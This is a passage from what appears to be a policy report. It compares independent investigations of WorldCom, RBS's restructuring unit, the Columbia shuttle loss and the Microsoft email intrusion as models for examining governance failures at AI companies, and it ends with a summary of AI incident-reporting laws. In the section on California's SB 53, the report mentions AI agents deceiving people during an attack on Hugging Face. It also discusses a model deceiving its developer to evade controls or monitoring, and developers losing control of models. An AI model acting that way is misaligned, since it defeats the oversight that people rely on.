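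Even with new directors, a court order and a bankruptcy, WorldCom cooperated less when it still had something to lose. Thornburgh praised its help in general but called it unsatisfactory on the tax scheme, where documents arrived slowly and some never came. WorldCom was still using the scheme, and state tax authorities could demand large sums if they successfully challenged it. An AI company would have many more subjects on which openness could hurt it, including the safety of models it was still selling.

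Early publication also hampered the investigation. After Thornburgh's second report and the resignations, he couldn't interview WorldCom's staff for about 50 days, partly because many of them wanted to hire their own lawyers first. When the interviews resumed, the witnesses were more guarded. He advised future examiners to consider this before publishing interim findings. He also regretted not asking for subpoenas sooner when people delayed handing over documents.

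Trade secrets are a more reasonable objection to AI companies publishing similar reports in full. WorldCom's fraud had nothing to do with its network or technology, so its competitors learned little of technical value from the 340 pages. An investigator at an AI company might have to describe how a model was trained or how someone could attack it, and the company could fairly remove those details. But trade secrets don't explain why it would withhold an account of what a chief executive told the directors. The passage about Fastow, Skilling and the finance committee contains no technical secrets, and a similar passage about OpenAI's safety review wouldn't either.

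In September 2002 the bankruptcy court ordered WorldCom to give Thornburgh everything he asked for, including confidential legal advice, and specified that this would not waive any privilege. General Cable had no such protection when its lawyers briefed the SEC. Protection like WorldCom's would be very useful to an AI company that wants to be open with an outside investigator, but the company would need a court or a change in the law to provide it.

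A monitor is easier to arrange, because the company doesn't have to be bankrupt. The court appointed Breeden 18 days before WorldCom filed for bankruptcy, after a regulator had sued and the company had agreed to the appointment. California's suit against OpenAI could end in a similar arrangement if both sides accepted one. Somebody else would still need to find out what had happened before the monitor started on reforms. Breeden could concentrate on reforms in August 2003 because the other two investigators had already published hundreds of pages on what went wrong.

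## Royal Bank of Scotland, 2014–19: a review ordered by a regulator

UK financial regulators can order an outside investigation of a solvent company without going to court. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them require a report by an independent expert, known as a skilled person. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave, used this power on Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) after business customers accused the bank of mistreating them. RBS had to pay for the report and couldn't rewrite it. But the FCA kept the full text from the public for 17 months, until a committee of MPs released it.

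### How a skilled person review works

The regulator sets the scope of every review and the firm pays for it, as the FCA explains. The firm often helps to choose the investigator too. According to BDO's *What is a Section 166 or Skilled Person Review?*, the firm usually proposes three candidates, says which it prefers, and signs a contract with the one the regulator approves. The regulator can also appoint someone directly, which is safer if it doubts the firm would pick a tough investigator.

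A skilled person can look into any matter on which the regulator could demand documents or information. Under the Act, anyone who provides or has provided services to the firm must give the skilled person reasonable help, and the regulator can ask a court to enforce this duty. Unlike US authorities, skilled persons don't issue subpoenas, and customers can decline to talk to them.

The report goes to the regulator. The firm normally gets a copy and can comment on a draft, but it doesn't control the final version.

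The FCA used the power 44 times in 2022–23, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Overview*. Governance reviews have their own category, which isn't large. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* lists one among the eight ordered in the first quarter of the 2026/27 financial year.

### The allegations and the terms of reference

RBS's Global Restructuring Group (GRG) took over the accounts of business customers in financial difficulty. At its peak it handled 16,000 companies, according to *FCA abandons disciplinary action against RBS GRG senior managers* (Thomas, 2018). In November 2013 the businessman Lawrence Tomlinson published a report accusing the bank of pushing viable businesses into distress to profit from them.

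RBS hired the law firm Clifford Chance to examine this central allegation. In April 2014 the firm reported finding "no evidence" of such a scheme. The journalist Ian Fraser notes that the firm did confirm some of Tomlinson's other complaints, including that GRG's fees were opaque. The FCA ordered a separate review of a broader range of his allegations.

The FCA appointed Promontory, a consultancy that advises on financial regulation, without letting RBS propose candidates. The FCA's *Final Requirement Notice* (2014) sets out the terms. In phase 1, Promontory would establish how GRG had treated small and medium-sized businesses between 2008 and 2013, and whether any mistreatment was widespread or systematic. If it was, the FCA could order a second phase on the root causes, including whether managers had known about the mistreatment or approved it.

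The FCA also protected customers who gave evidence. Promontory needed a customer's consent before it could tell RBS the details of a complaint. If RBS couldn't respond properly without those details, Promontory would normally have to leave the allegation out or state that the bank hadn't had a fair chance to answer it. RBS later objected that it couldn't investigate some complaints about its staff. That is a drawback of confidentiality, but a small business that still owes a bank money has good reason to keep its evidence from the bank.

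The APPG on Fair Business Banking, a group of MPs and peers, still thought the scope was too narrow. It objected that the FCA had left out companies with more than £20 million of debt, and that Promontory hadn't properly examined whether complex interest-rate products mis-sold by RBS had caused the customers' difficulties in the first place.

### What Promontory found

Promontory studied 207 cases, of which 178 were a representative sample and 29 came from customers who had contacted Tomlinson. A typical case filled about ten binders. RBS supplied some 270,000 emails and almost 1.5 million pages of other material.

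The main results appear in FCA's *A report on an independent review of Royal Bank of Scotland Group* (2017), a summary that the regulator wrote:

- GRG had treated customers inappropriately in 86% of the 207 cases.
- More than a third of the 5,900 businesses transferred to GRG in the period were not viable at the time, whatever the bank did.
- Among the potentially viable businesses in the representative sample, 16% had probably suffered "material financial distress" because of GRG's inappropriate actions.
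- Nine kinds of failure were widespread. For example, staff raised prices without considering whether the customer could survive, handled complaints unfairly and gave customers misleading information.

If the sample was representative, 16% is roughly 600 businesses. Promontory cautioned that it could seldom prove cause and effect, because the financial crisis was hurting the same firms.

But Promontory didn't uphold Tomlinson's most serious allegation. It found that almost all the businesses had shown clear signs of trouble before RBS transferred them, and that the bank hadn't set out to engineer transfers. Tony Boorman, Promontory's managing director, told MPs that two cases had raised concerns about targeting but there was no general practice of it (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence* on GRG, 2018).

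Boorman also contradicted RBS's chief executive, Ross McEwan, who had said in 2014 that GRG turned round the vast majority of the businesses it worked with. Boorman said that only about one in ten of those Promontory studied had returned to normal banking with RBS. The committee's chair, Nicky Morgan, recalled in Parallel Parliament's *RBS Global Restructuring Group and SMEs Debate* (2018) that the bank had already apologised to the committee for earlier misleading evidence about GRG's role and objectives.

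### A defensive bank

Boorman called RBS's approach "unduly defensive". The bank tried hard to find documents, but its records were scattered across several systems, and Promontory usually couldn't interview front-line staff who had left. *Know Your Customer*, an article in a leasing magazine, quotes Promontory as saying that it didn't think RBS had withheld anything that would have changed the conclusions, but that it couldn't rule out that the bank had at times limited itself to "narrow compliance" with requests.

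RBS also disputed many of the findings. McEwan told the committee that the correct figure for businesses that had suffered material financial distress was zero, not 16%. The bank argued, among other things, that it had never collected some of the fees. Boorman answered that a business owner who hears that the bank will quadruple its fees may take drastic steps to avoid them, even if the bank never charges them.

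Promontory let RBS comment on the draft, but accepted only corrections of fact. The FCA itself then spent months checking samples of the evidence. Its chief executive, Andrew Bailey, told MPs that the report "stands up" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2017). The FCA's check made the findings more credible than Promontory's word alone, but also added to the delay.

### What did the managers know?

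Promontory found that five of the failures were systematic as well as widespread. The FCA had defined "systematic" as an intentional and coordinated strategy. Promontory read "intentional" broadly, to include failing to act on the inevitable and foreseeable consequences of a decision. Boorman described the strategy as in some respects "one of omission rather than commission".

Such a conclusion is hard to reach without judging the people in charge. Promontory also made findings about what managers at GRG and elsewhere in RBS knew, or ought to have known, about the failures. But its phase 1 mandate didn't include assigning responsibility to individuals, and when MPs pressed Boorman on who was to blame, he declined to go beyond the report.

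Phase 2 was supposed to examine that question in detail. Boorman believed the conditions for it had been met, but the FCA opened its own investigation instead of ordering it. There was a case for this, since the FCA, unlike a consultancy, had enforcement powers. But it moved the most important question about RBS's governance from an outside expert, who would have had to write a report on it, to a regulator that normally investigates in private.

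### Why the FCA wouldn't publish the report

The FCA received the final report in September 2016 and published a short statement of its conclusions that November. The BBC obtained a leaked copy of the 361-page report in August 2017. The FCA, RBS and Promontory each looked for the source of the leak and didn't find it. Mortgage Solutions (2017) reported that Morgan argued the regulator could no longer control what was released next, and that the balance had "tipped firmly in favour of full publication".

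The FCA published a 39-page interim summary in October and a final summary in November, but continued to withhold the report. Promontory wanted the FCA to publish the whole report, with redactions where necessary.

One obstacle was section 348 of the same Act, which makes it a crime to disclose confidential information the regulator has received unless the people who supplied it and the people it concerns consent. RBS and Promontory consented to the summary. The FCA hadn't asked the individuals identified in the report, because it expected that asking them would be slow and would end in heavy redactions if some refused.

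The law firm RPC's *FCA allows confidential report to be scrutinised by Treasury Select Committee* gave a more general reason for secrecy. Firms that fear publication may cooperate less with skilled persons. This is a reasonable worry, but the FCA had warned RBS from the start that it might publish the report. The regulator had also told Promontory to put confidential material in a separate annex so that it could release the rest. Boorman said Promontory had tried to write the report that way.

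### Fairness to the people criticised

The other obstacle was that managers hadn't had a chance to answer the findings about what they knew. UK inquiries often send people the criticisms they plan to publish and invite a response. Lawyers call this Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court over a critical government report in the 1970s.

The barrister Andrew Green reviewed Maxwellisation for the Treasury Committee in 2016 and explained his conclusions to MPs in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). The law requires that people get a fair chance to respond before publication if a criticism could harm their interests, including their career or reputation. It doesn't require a separate round of letters for someone who has already answered the substance of the criticism in an interview. Green thought inquiries were being cautious and used the process far too often,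 and that 21 days was generally long enough for replies.

Responses can also improve a report. Ten of the twelve inquiry authors who had used the process and gave evidence to Green found it generally helpful, for example in correcting factual errors. But the process can cause long delays if investigators haven't shown witnesses the relevant documents earlier. Green suspected this was why a report on the failure of the bank HBOS came out 14 months late.

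By Green's standard, the FCA was right that it couldn't fairly publish the findings about RBS's managers as they stood. But the FCA was largely responsible for this. It had postponed questions about managers to a second phase and then cancelled that phase, so nobody put the criticisms to them. It also had the draft for 18 months before it published the interim summary, ample time for a 21-day process. The FCA cited "cogent legal and practical reasons" for not starting one. It may not have wanted to reveal what it knew to people it was still investigating, but it didn't say so explicitly.

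### How MPs released it

RBS told the Treasury Committee on 30 January 2018 that it wouldn't object to the report being published. The FCA responded in its *Statement on RBS's Global Restructuring Group* that it was now willing to publish the report, but only after finishing its own investigation and asking the individuals for consent. By February a version was already circulating publicly.

Morgan gave the FCA until 16 February to publish the report or hand it over, and PoliticsHome reported that the FCA risked being held in contempt of Parliament if it did neither. Bailey replied in the FCA's *RBS Global Restructuring Group (GRG)* (2018) that the FCA would provide the report once Morgan confirmed the order. He also cautioned the committee about the precedent of using parliamentary privilege, which protects MPs from legal action over their proceedings, to publish something the regulator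 believed it couldn't lawfully publish itself.

The committee released the full text on 20 February and invited the people named in it to comment (Scottish Financial Review, *RBS small business scandal report published*, 2018). The committee cited an "overwhelming public interest" (Financial Reporter, *Treasury Committee publishes full FCA report into RBS*).

### What the summary had left out

Green had compared the interim summary with the full report in October 2017 and judged it fair, balanced and free of material omissions. He asked for some additions, including findings on how RBS transferred customers in Northern Ireland, and the FCA accepted his recommendations. But he pointed out that the summary left out how much GRG's managers had known, according to HuffPost's *FCA Publishes Final Summary Of Report Into RBS Restructuring Unit*.

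The summary was therefore a good account of how GRG had treated its customers, but a poor account of how RBS's leaders had let it happen. The FCA said that it had removed the findings about RBS's leaders and explained why. OpenAI gave readers of its summary of the WilmerHale review no such guide to what was missing.

The interim summary also did not reproduce any documents or extracts from the case assessments. The full report quoted an internal memo called "Just Hit Budget", whose author urged colleagues to let customers "hang themselves" and recommended fees such as £5,300, because a round £5,000 would seem arbitrary. City AM's *Treasury Select Committee publishes full “disgraceful” report into RBS’ restructuring unit* reports Promontory's finding that staff had "widely circulated" the memo and that nobody senior had challenged it. Boorman had told MPs three weeks earlier that it had reached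 one regional office, perhaps two, so "widely" may mean only within those offices. The memo is weak evidence about the whole bank, but it shows the attitude behind the fees more clearly than the FCA's phrase "a culture of deal making".

### How the FCA's own investigation ended

In July 2018 the FCA announced that it wouldn't discipline any senior managers. The FCA's powers were very limited because commercial lending was largely unregulated, and it thought a case would have no reasonable prospect of success.

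The FCA published its final report in June 2019. It found no evidence that senior managers had been dishonest or lacked integrity, and blamed an "absence of regulatory rules" by which to judge their performance, according to Bloomberg's *RBS, Executives Are Out of FCA Reach Following GRG Scandal* (2019). RBS's chairman, Howard Davies, welcomed the outcome and repeated the bank's apology to customers it had treated badly (RBS, 2019). A group of MPs called the report a "whitewash" that failed to establish whether senior managers had known about the mistreatment (Chapman, *Investigation into disgraced RBS small business unit branded a 'whitewash' by MPs*, 2019).

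The FCA's finding does not amount to an endorsement of the managers. An honest executive can still neglect to ask what is happening to customers, and Promontory had described a failure of oversight. The FCA says newer rules make senior managers at the firms it authorises accountable for all their firms' activities, including unregulated ones, but it couldn't apply those rules to events before 2014.

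### What the appointment achieved

The FCA's control over the appointment mattered most at the start. Clifford Chance, working for RBS, had examined one allegation and found no evidence for it. Promontory investigated a wider set of complaints, met just over half the customers in its sample and documented failures that the bank still denied. RBS couldn't narrow the questions or settle for an oral briefing, as OpenAI's committee did, because the FCA had required a written draft and a final report.

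The pressure also helped some customers. By October 2017 RBS had paid or offered about £115 million in refunds of complex fees and set up a complaints scheme with a retired judge to hear appeals. Both steps were voluntary, since the FCA had no power to order them.

The review was independent of RBS but not of the FCA, which decided whether to order phase 2, when to publish and which findings to leave out. The public got the full report only because someone leaked it and a committee of MPs had the power to demand it. Even then, readers had Promontory's findings about the managers without the managers' replies, which phase 2 could have supplied.

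## Columbia, 2003, and Microsoft, 2024: public boards that examined organisations

The FCA cancelled the phase of the RBS review that would have explained how managers let the mistreatment happen. Two US public boards did examine that kind of question and published their findings. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the loss of a space shuttle partly to how NASA managed its flights. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board blamed an intrusion into Microsoft's email service on the company's security culture. Neither board tried to decide who deserved punishment. Accident investigators have long worked this way, but the approach is hard to apply when the question is whether a chief executive lied.

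### A board that NASA had planned in advance

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during the launch and damaged the left wing. NASA had written a plan for such a disaster after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, activated an investigation board about an hour and a half after Mission Control lost contact, and the members met the next evening, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

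The plan reserved seven seats for holders of particular government jobs, such as the Air Force's chief of safety and the head of accident investigation at the Federal Aviation Administration. This was a good safeguard because nobody could choose those members to suit the accident. But NASA still had a lot of influence. O'Keefe picked Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, as chairman and filled the one vacant seat with Scott Hubbard, the director of a NASA research centre. NASA also supplied two non-voting members and the first administrative staff, and the board's charter came from NASA's plan.

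Representative Sherwood Boehlert, who co-chaired a congressional hearing on the accident, objected that the charter's words "simply do not guarantee the independence" that O'Keefe and Gehman had promised. SpaceNews reported that he accepted both men were sincere but wanted the wording to match their intentions before any dispute arose. He also wanted the board to have more members.

Gehman and his colleagues were unhappy with the charter too. O'Keefe signed a new one on 18 February, after three drafts. Under the new terms:

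- the board could investigate however it saw fit, without following NASA's standard procedures or waiting for its approval;
- it had its own staff and records, and a budget that Gehman oversaw;
- Gehman could appoint more members;
- members who disagreed with the conclusions could write minority reports;
- Congress, the White House, NASA, the crew's families and the public would all get the report at the same time.

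Five people joined the board between 6 February and 5 March, including the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Douglas Osheroff and the former astronaut Sally Ride. That brought the total to 13.

On 25 February Gehman asked O'Keefe to remove from the investigation the senior managers who had prepared and run Columbia's flight. O'Keefe reassigned several people, and the two non-voting NASA members returned to their usual jobs. But the board still needed NASA's expertise. According to SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Executive Summary* (2003), about 400 NASA engineers supported the inquiry, alongside more than 120 staff. The board therefore formed its own team of technical experts to decide which of NASA's analyses needed an independent check, and to run tests where necessary.

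The board took similar care with evidence. NASA had impounded data and equipment straight after the accident, locking the door of Mission Control while staff copied the flight records. Nobody could release this material without Gehman's approval. At first the board kept its files on a NASA database, but it decided this was unacceptable and had the Justice Department set up a separate server. NASA's task force couldn't see the documents the board produced there.

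The board still had some ties to NASA. Hubbard kept his seat, and NASA administered the money that paid the outside members. O'Keefe could also have refused to sign the new charter, although that would have been difficult with Congress watching. The main lesson is that a plan written in advance got the investigation started within hours, but NASA had written the plan for investigating itself, and other people had to spend the first weeks correcting it.

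### Interviews that NASA's managers couldn't read

The board conducted more than 200 formal interviews and promised the witnesses confidentiality. It reasoned that people who have made a mistake, or who know that a colleague was negligent, are often afraid of being fired or prosecuted if they speak up. They may also be more willing to speculate about what is wrong with their organisation if nobody will quote them.

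Witnesses didn't testify under oath. Investigators recorded and transcribed what they said, and the witnesses signed the transcripts to confirm their accuracy. Only the 13 board members and a few authorised staff could read the transcripts, though members of Congress had limited access under a written agreement. The public couldn't obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act. NASA's inspector general could attend the board's proceedings, except those that involved confidential statements.

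This is almost the reverse of an *Upjohn* warning. At NASA the promise was to the witness, not the employer, and the witness's managers were supposed to be shut out. The arrangement was imperfect because Hubbard, one of the 13 people who could read everything, ran a NASA centre.

The drawback of this candour is that readers of the report can't check what the witnesses said. The board partly made up for this by holding public hearings, where Ronald Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, was among the first to answer questions. It also released significant findings as they emerged.

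### Why the board blamed management as well as foam

In July 2003, investigators tested the physical explanation by firing a piece of foam at a shuttle wing panel. The foam tore a large hole in it. The board also wanted to know why NASA had kept flying shuttles that shed foam, and why managers hadn't discovered the damage during the 16-day flight.

Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without destroying one, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers who worried about Columbia's wing wanted pictures of it in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, an article on Space.com, quotes a list of signals that NASA missed before both shuttle disasters. The list includes the missing pictures, concerns that nobody voiced, and information left out of briefings.

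NASA's first briefings to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a strong safety culture, but investigators found a much weaker one. In its chapter on organisational causes, the board wrote that managers' attitudes and decisions had been "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic". It concluded that the management of the shuttle programme was "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

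"As much" is a judgement that no experiment with a wing panel could confirm. Warnings are also easier to recognise in hindsight, but the board had stronger evidence. The commission that investigated Challenger had complained of a "silent safety" system without enough staff, independence or authority, and the same weaknesses were there 17 years later under different managers. Getting the missing pictures might also have saved the crew. A NASA study for the board found that another shuttle might have been able to rescue them if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

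Warwick, writing for *Flight International*, reports that one board member, Brigadier General Duane Deal, thought the board had buried or dropped some of its tougher recommendations. Outsiders could take his complaint into account when they read the report, but they don't know whether the two directors who oversaw the WilmerHale review ever disagreed.

### What NASA changed

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted its "return-to-flight" recommendations, most of them technical, carried out before the next flight, and NASA had to satisfy an outside task group that it had done so. The board treated the wider organisational and cultural changes as medium-term work. This was realistic, because an agency can't change its culture by a launch date, but it meant that NASA could resume flights before anyone knew whether it had dealt with the organisational half of the board's diagnosis.

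The task group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, concluded in 2005 that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 return-to-flight recommendations. The other three concerned preventing debris from the tank, toughening the shuttle and making repairs in orbit. Seven members added a much harsher statement, criticising NASA's leadership and saying it hadn't learned some of the lessons of the accident. On the next flight, that July, a large piece of foam came off the tank again. It missed the shuttle, and NASA waited almost a year before launching another.

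NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia and lost no more crews. That is encouraging but weak evidence of a better culture, because the flawed organisation that the board described had flown 87 missions safely between Challenger and Columbia.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 and modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US plane crashes. The Secretary of Homeland Security, or the director of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, decided what it would investigate. Its third review concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government had used a stolen Microsoft cryptographic key to get into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary.

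Twelve members took part in the Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry, according to its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Eight were federal officials from bodies such as the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA. The other four came from outside government and served in a personal capacity.

Several of the usual members stayed out of the review. Members had to file financial disclosures and step aside if a review covered their employer's products or a competitor's, and career ethics lawyers at the Department of Homeland Security approved each decision (CISA, 2024). The board's chair, Robert Silvers, said in *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024) that the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, withdrew because she worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch took her place. He had co-founded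 CrowdStrike, which also competes with Microsoft in security products, but he no longer worked there.

These rules handled commercial conflicts of interest better than governmental ones. The FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA all gave evidence to a board that included their officials. The federal government was also Microsoft's customer and had approved its cloud services for official use. The board recommended changes to that approval process, but its members were badly placed to judge how well their own agencies had done.

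The board had no subpoena power, so it relied on voluntary cooperation. It gathered briefings and written answers from 20 organisations, including other cloud companies and the government departments that the hackers had targeted. Silvers said that Microsoft cooperated fully and answered every question as well as it could. The board could do little to check this beyond comparing the company's answers with what others said.

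Silvers also described a way to pressure companies without a subpoena. CISA would ask the big cloud providers every year which of the recommended security measures they used, and would publish the names of any that refused to answer. This might work on a company that sells security to its customers, but it would probably have less effect on a board of directors that wants to keep quiet about its chief executive.

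### The findings on Microsoft's culture

The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and gave seven reasons, which vary in strength.

The best evidence concerns choices that Microsoft made over several years. Companies are supposed to replace cryptographic keys regularly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had manually replaced the type of key that the hackers stole, but it stopped in 2021 after a large outage and hadn't finished a system to do it automatically. The stolen key dated from 2016 and still worked in 2023. The board also talked to Google, Amazon and Oracle, so it could show that other providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. This made it harder to argue that the board was applying an impossible standard with hindsight.

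Other reasons are less persuasive. One was a separate Russian intrusion that the board hadn't investigated. Another was the importance of Microsoft's products, which is a good reason to expect high standards but isn't evidence of whether the company met them.

The board's most relevant finding on how companies report on themselves is that Microsoft left an inaccurate blog post uncorrected for months. In the post, published on 6 September 2023 and presented as the results of its investigation, Microsoft wrote that the hackers had most probably obtained the key from a "crash dump", a snapshot that a computer saves when a program fails. Soon afterwards the company realised it had no evidence that the key had been in any such file. It told the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

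The board rightly rejected Microsoft's argument that the errors were "not material". Customers who read the post would have thought that Microsoft knew how the hackers had got in and had closed the gap. The company still didn't know how they had got in when the board finished its work.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had less success finding out why the post had stayed up. When it asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft answered that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice, an objection that even a subpoena might not have overcome. The board therefore wrote that "Microsoft" had chosen to leave the error uncorrected, without identifying who made that choice or whether the directors knew. It did report the refusal, so readers can tell where its explanation is incomplete.

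The Columbia board had investigated more deeply because it interviewed individuals about what they had thought and done. The Cyber Safety Review Board mostly heard from organisations, and it attributes Microsoft's evidence to the company. It could establish from this that Microsoft had put other priorities ahead of security, but not whether engineers had objected or what happened to them if they did.

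### Microsoft's response

The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan with dates for security reforms and hold senior managers to it. It also suggested that the company put new features on hold until it had made substantial improvements.

Unlike RBS, which had fought Promontory's report, Microsoft didn't fight the board's. In May 2024 Satya Nadella told all employees to put security ahead of new products, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. On the same day its head of security, Charlie Bell, published a plan that, according to Pell and colleagues, addressed all the board's recommendations. A month later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for all the problems in the report.

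Two board members spoke well of Microsoft's efforts. Silvers called the plan serious, and Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen significant work by the company on its older systems and basic security. Both commented within about two months of publication, too early to know how much had changed. The board might have checked later, but it didn't last long enough.

### The end of the board

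In January 2025, during President Trump's first week back in office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory boards. The boards included the Cyber Safety Review Board and a separate AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The department said it was "eliminating the misuse of resources" in a memo that SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* describes as terse. The Cyber Safety Review Board was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies.

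Troy Edgar, Trump's nominee for deputy secretary of Homeland Security, said the board would return "at the right time" (MeriTalk's *DHS Nominee Says Cyber Safety Review Board Will Be Reconstituted*). A group of senators asked for its return in a letter that Senator Warner's office (2025) published in May. By November 2026 it still hadn't returned. Rosenzweig (2026), a former Homeland Security official, pointed out in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that nobody had finished the Salt Typhoon review, and that the government had no independent body to explain a run of serious computer outages that month.

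Members of Congress have proposed replacements. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, with subpoena power and its own technical staff. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to the same party. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that AI companies currently control the scope and timing of outside inquiries such as METR's. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

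A board created by statute would be harder to abolish than one whose members a department could dismiss by memo, though fixed terms might not stop a president from removing its members. Markey's board would review only attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, near misses, and weaknesses in the AI supply chain. It could have examined how OpenAI supervised its agents if an attack fell within its remit, but not a company board's loss of trust in its chief executive.

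### How accident investigators separate learning from blame

Before choosing its own approach, the Columbia board studied how the NTSB, the Air Force and the Navy investigate accidents. Such investigators preserve the evidence, establish what happened and in what order, and then ask why each decision made sense to the people who made it. This last question shifts the inquiry from individuals to the organisation. If a manager ignored a warning because managers there routinely ignored that kind of warning, replacing that manager won't prevent the next accident.

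Investigators need people to talk, and people talk more freely if the investigation can't punish them. The Columbia board therefore declined to assign formal blame or decide legal liability. It left questions of personal responsibility to NASA and the congressional committees that oversee the agency.

US law also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over a matter the report mentions. This keeps the board from becoming an expert witness for one side, and it gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to dispute the report's wording. However, the NTSB's regulations let litigants use its investigators' factual reports, and the investigators can testify about what they observed but not give opinions on the cause. Crash victims' families can still sue and prove the same facts in other ways.

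The rule applies only to the NTSB. A customer suing Microsoft could try to put the Cyber Safety Review Board's report before a jury, and a judge would decide whether to allow it under the ordinary rules of evidence. A solvent company that expects to be sued therefore has more reason to be careful with a cyber board than an airline has with the NTSB.

Boards that investigate to learn rather than to blame still criticise people. The NTSB often finds that a crash was probably due to a pilot's error, and everyone in the industry knows who was flying. The board that examined Microsoft found that the company's security culture needed an overhaul, which reflected badly on its chief executive. But these boards leave others to decide what should happen to the people involved.

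### Can the separation hold when the question is honesty?

The approach works best when someone made an honest mistake. An engineer who underestimated the danger of foam can explain why it seemed safe, and investigators can learn from the explanation without deciding whether the engineer should keep their job.

Murati's testimony that Altman misled her about whether lawyers had exempted a model from safety review is a harder case. An investigator interested only in learning could report that a senior executive had received wrong information, and recommend that the lawyers confirm every exemption in writing. That would be useful, but OpenAI's directors would also need to know whether Altman knew the statement was false. Written confirmation might solve the problem if he had misunderstood the lawyers, but if he had lied, the directors would have to ask whether he had told them other things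 that were false. A finding that he had lied would assign blame, even if the investigation was meant only for learning.

Such a finding needs procedures that safety investigators deliberately avoid. An executive accused of lying should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it, which is difficult if the main witness spoke in confidence. Promontory had this problem at RBS when customers wouldn't let it show their complaints to the bank. Sworn testimony and cross-examination also matter more when two people give incompatible accounts of a private conversation. The executive has little to gain from the usual protections, such as a rule that keeps a report out of damages suits, because they could still lose their job.

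Confidential interviews could still help investigators understand the people around the executive. Investigators could ask why the directors depended on one person for information about safety checks, who noticed the discrepancies, and why those people hesitated to tell the board. They could answer most of these questions without deciding whether anyone lied, and the answers would be useful even if nobody had lied.

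Someone else would then have to investigate the executive's honesty, just as the Columbia board intended others to investigate personal responsibility. One risk is that the second investigation never happens, as phase 2 at RBS never did. Another is that the two investigations can't share evidence. The Columbia board promised to alert NASA and Congress if a confidential statement revealed a crime or wilful negligence. A lie to a company's directors may be neither, so under the same rule an investigator who learned of one in confidence might have to keep it from the directors.

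## What AI laws require, and what a standing procedure would contain

A company in California, New York or the European Union can dismiss its chief executive or overrule its safety committee without having to file an incident report under any AI law. These laws cover harm that AI systems cause and, in a few cases, dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused harm. They contain some parts of a procedure for governance breakdowns, such as rules on redactions and on protecting employees. Older rules for banks, public inquiries and aviation supply most of the rest.

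### What companies must report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

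- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

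A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only deception by a model can therefore trigger a report before anyone suffers harm. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' deception was serious enough. Whether it was is arguable.

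New York's RAISE Act uses the same four triggers but gives companies much less time to report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm briefing. The EU AI Act has one reporting rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply with the second rule by signing a voluntary code of practice that explains it in detail.

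| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four incidents above | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Reports are exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours from having good reason to believe one has happened; 24 hours for imminent danger | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Reports are exempt; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
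| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish the report |
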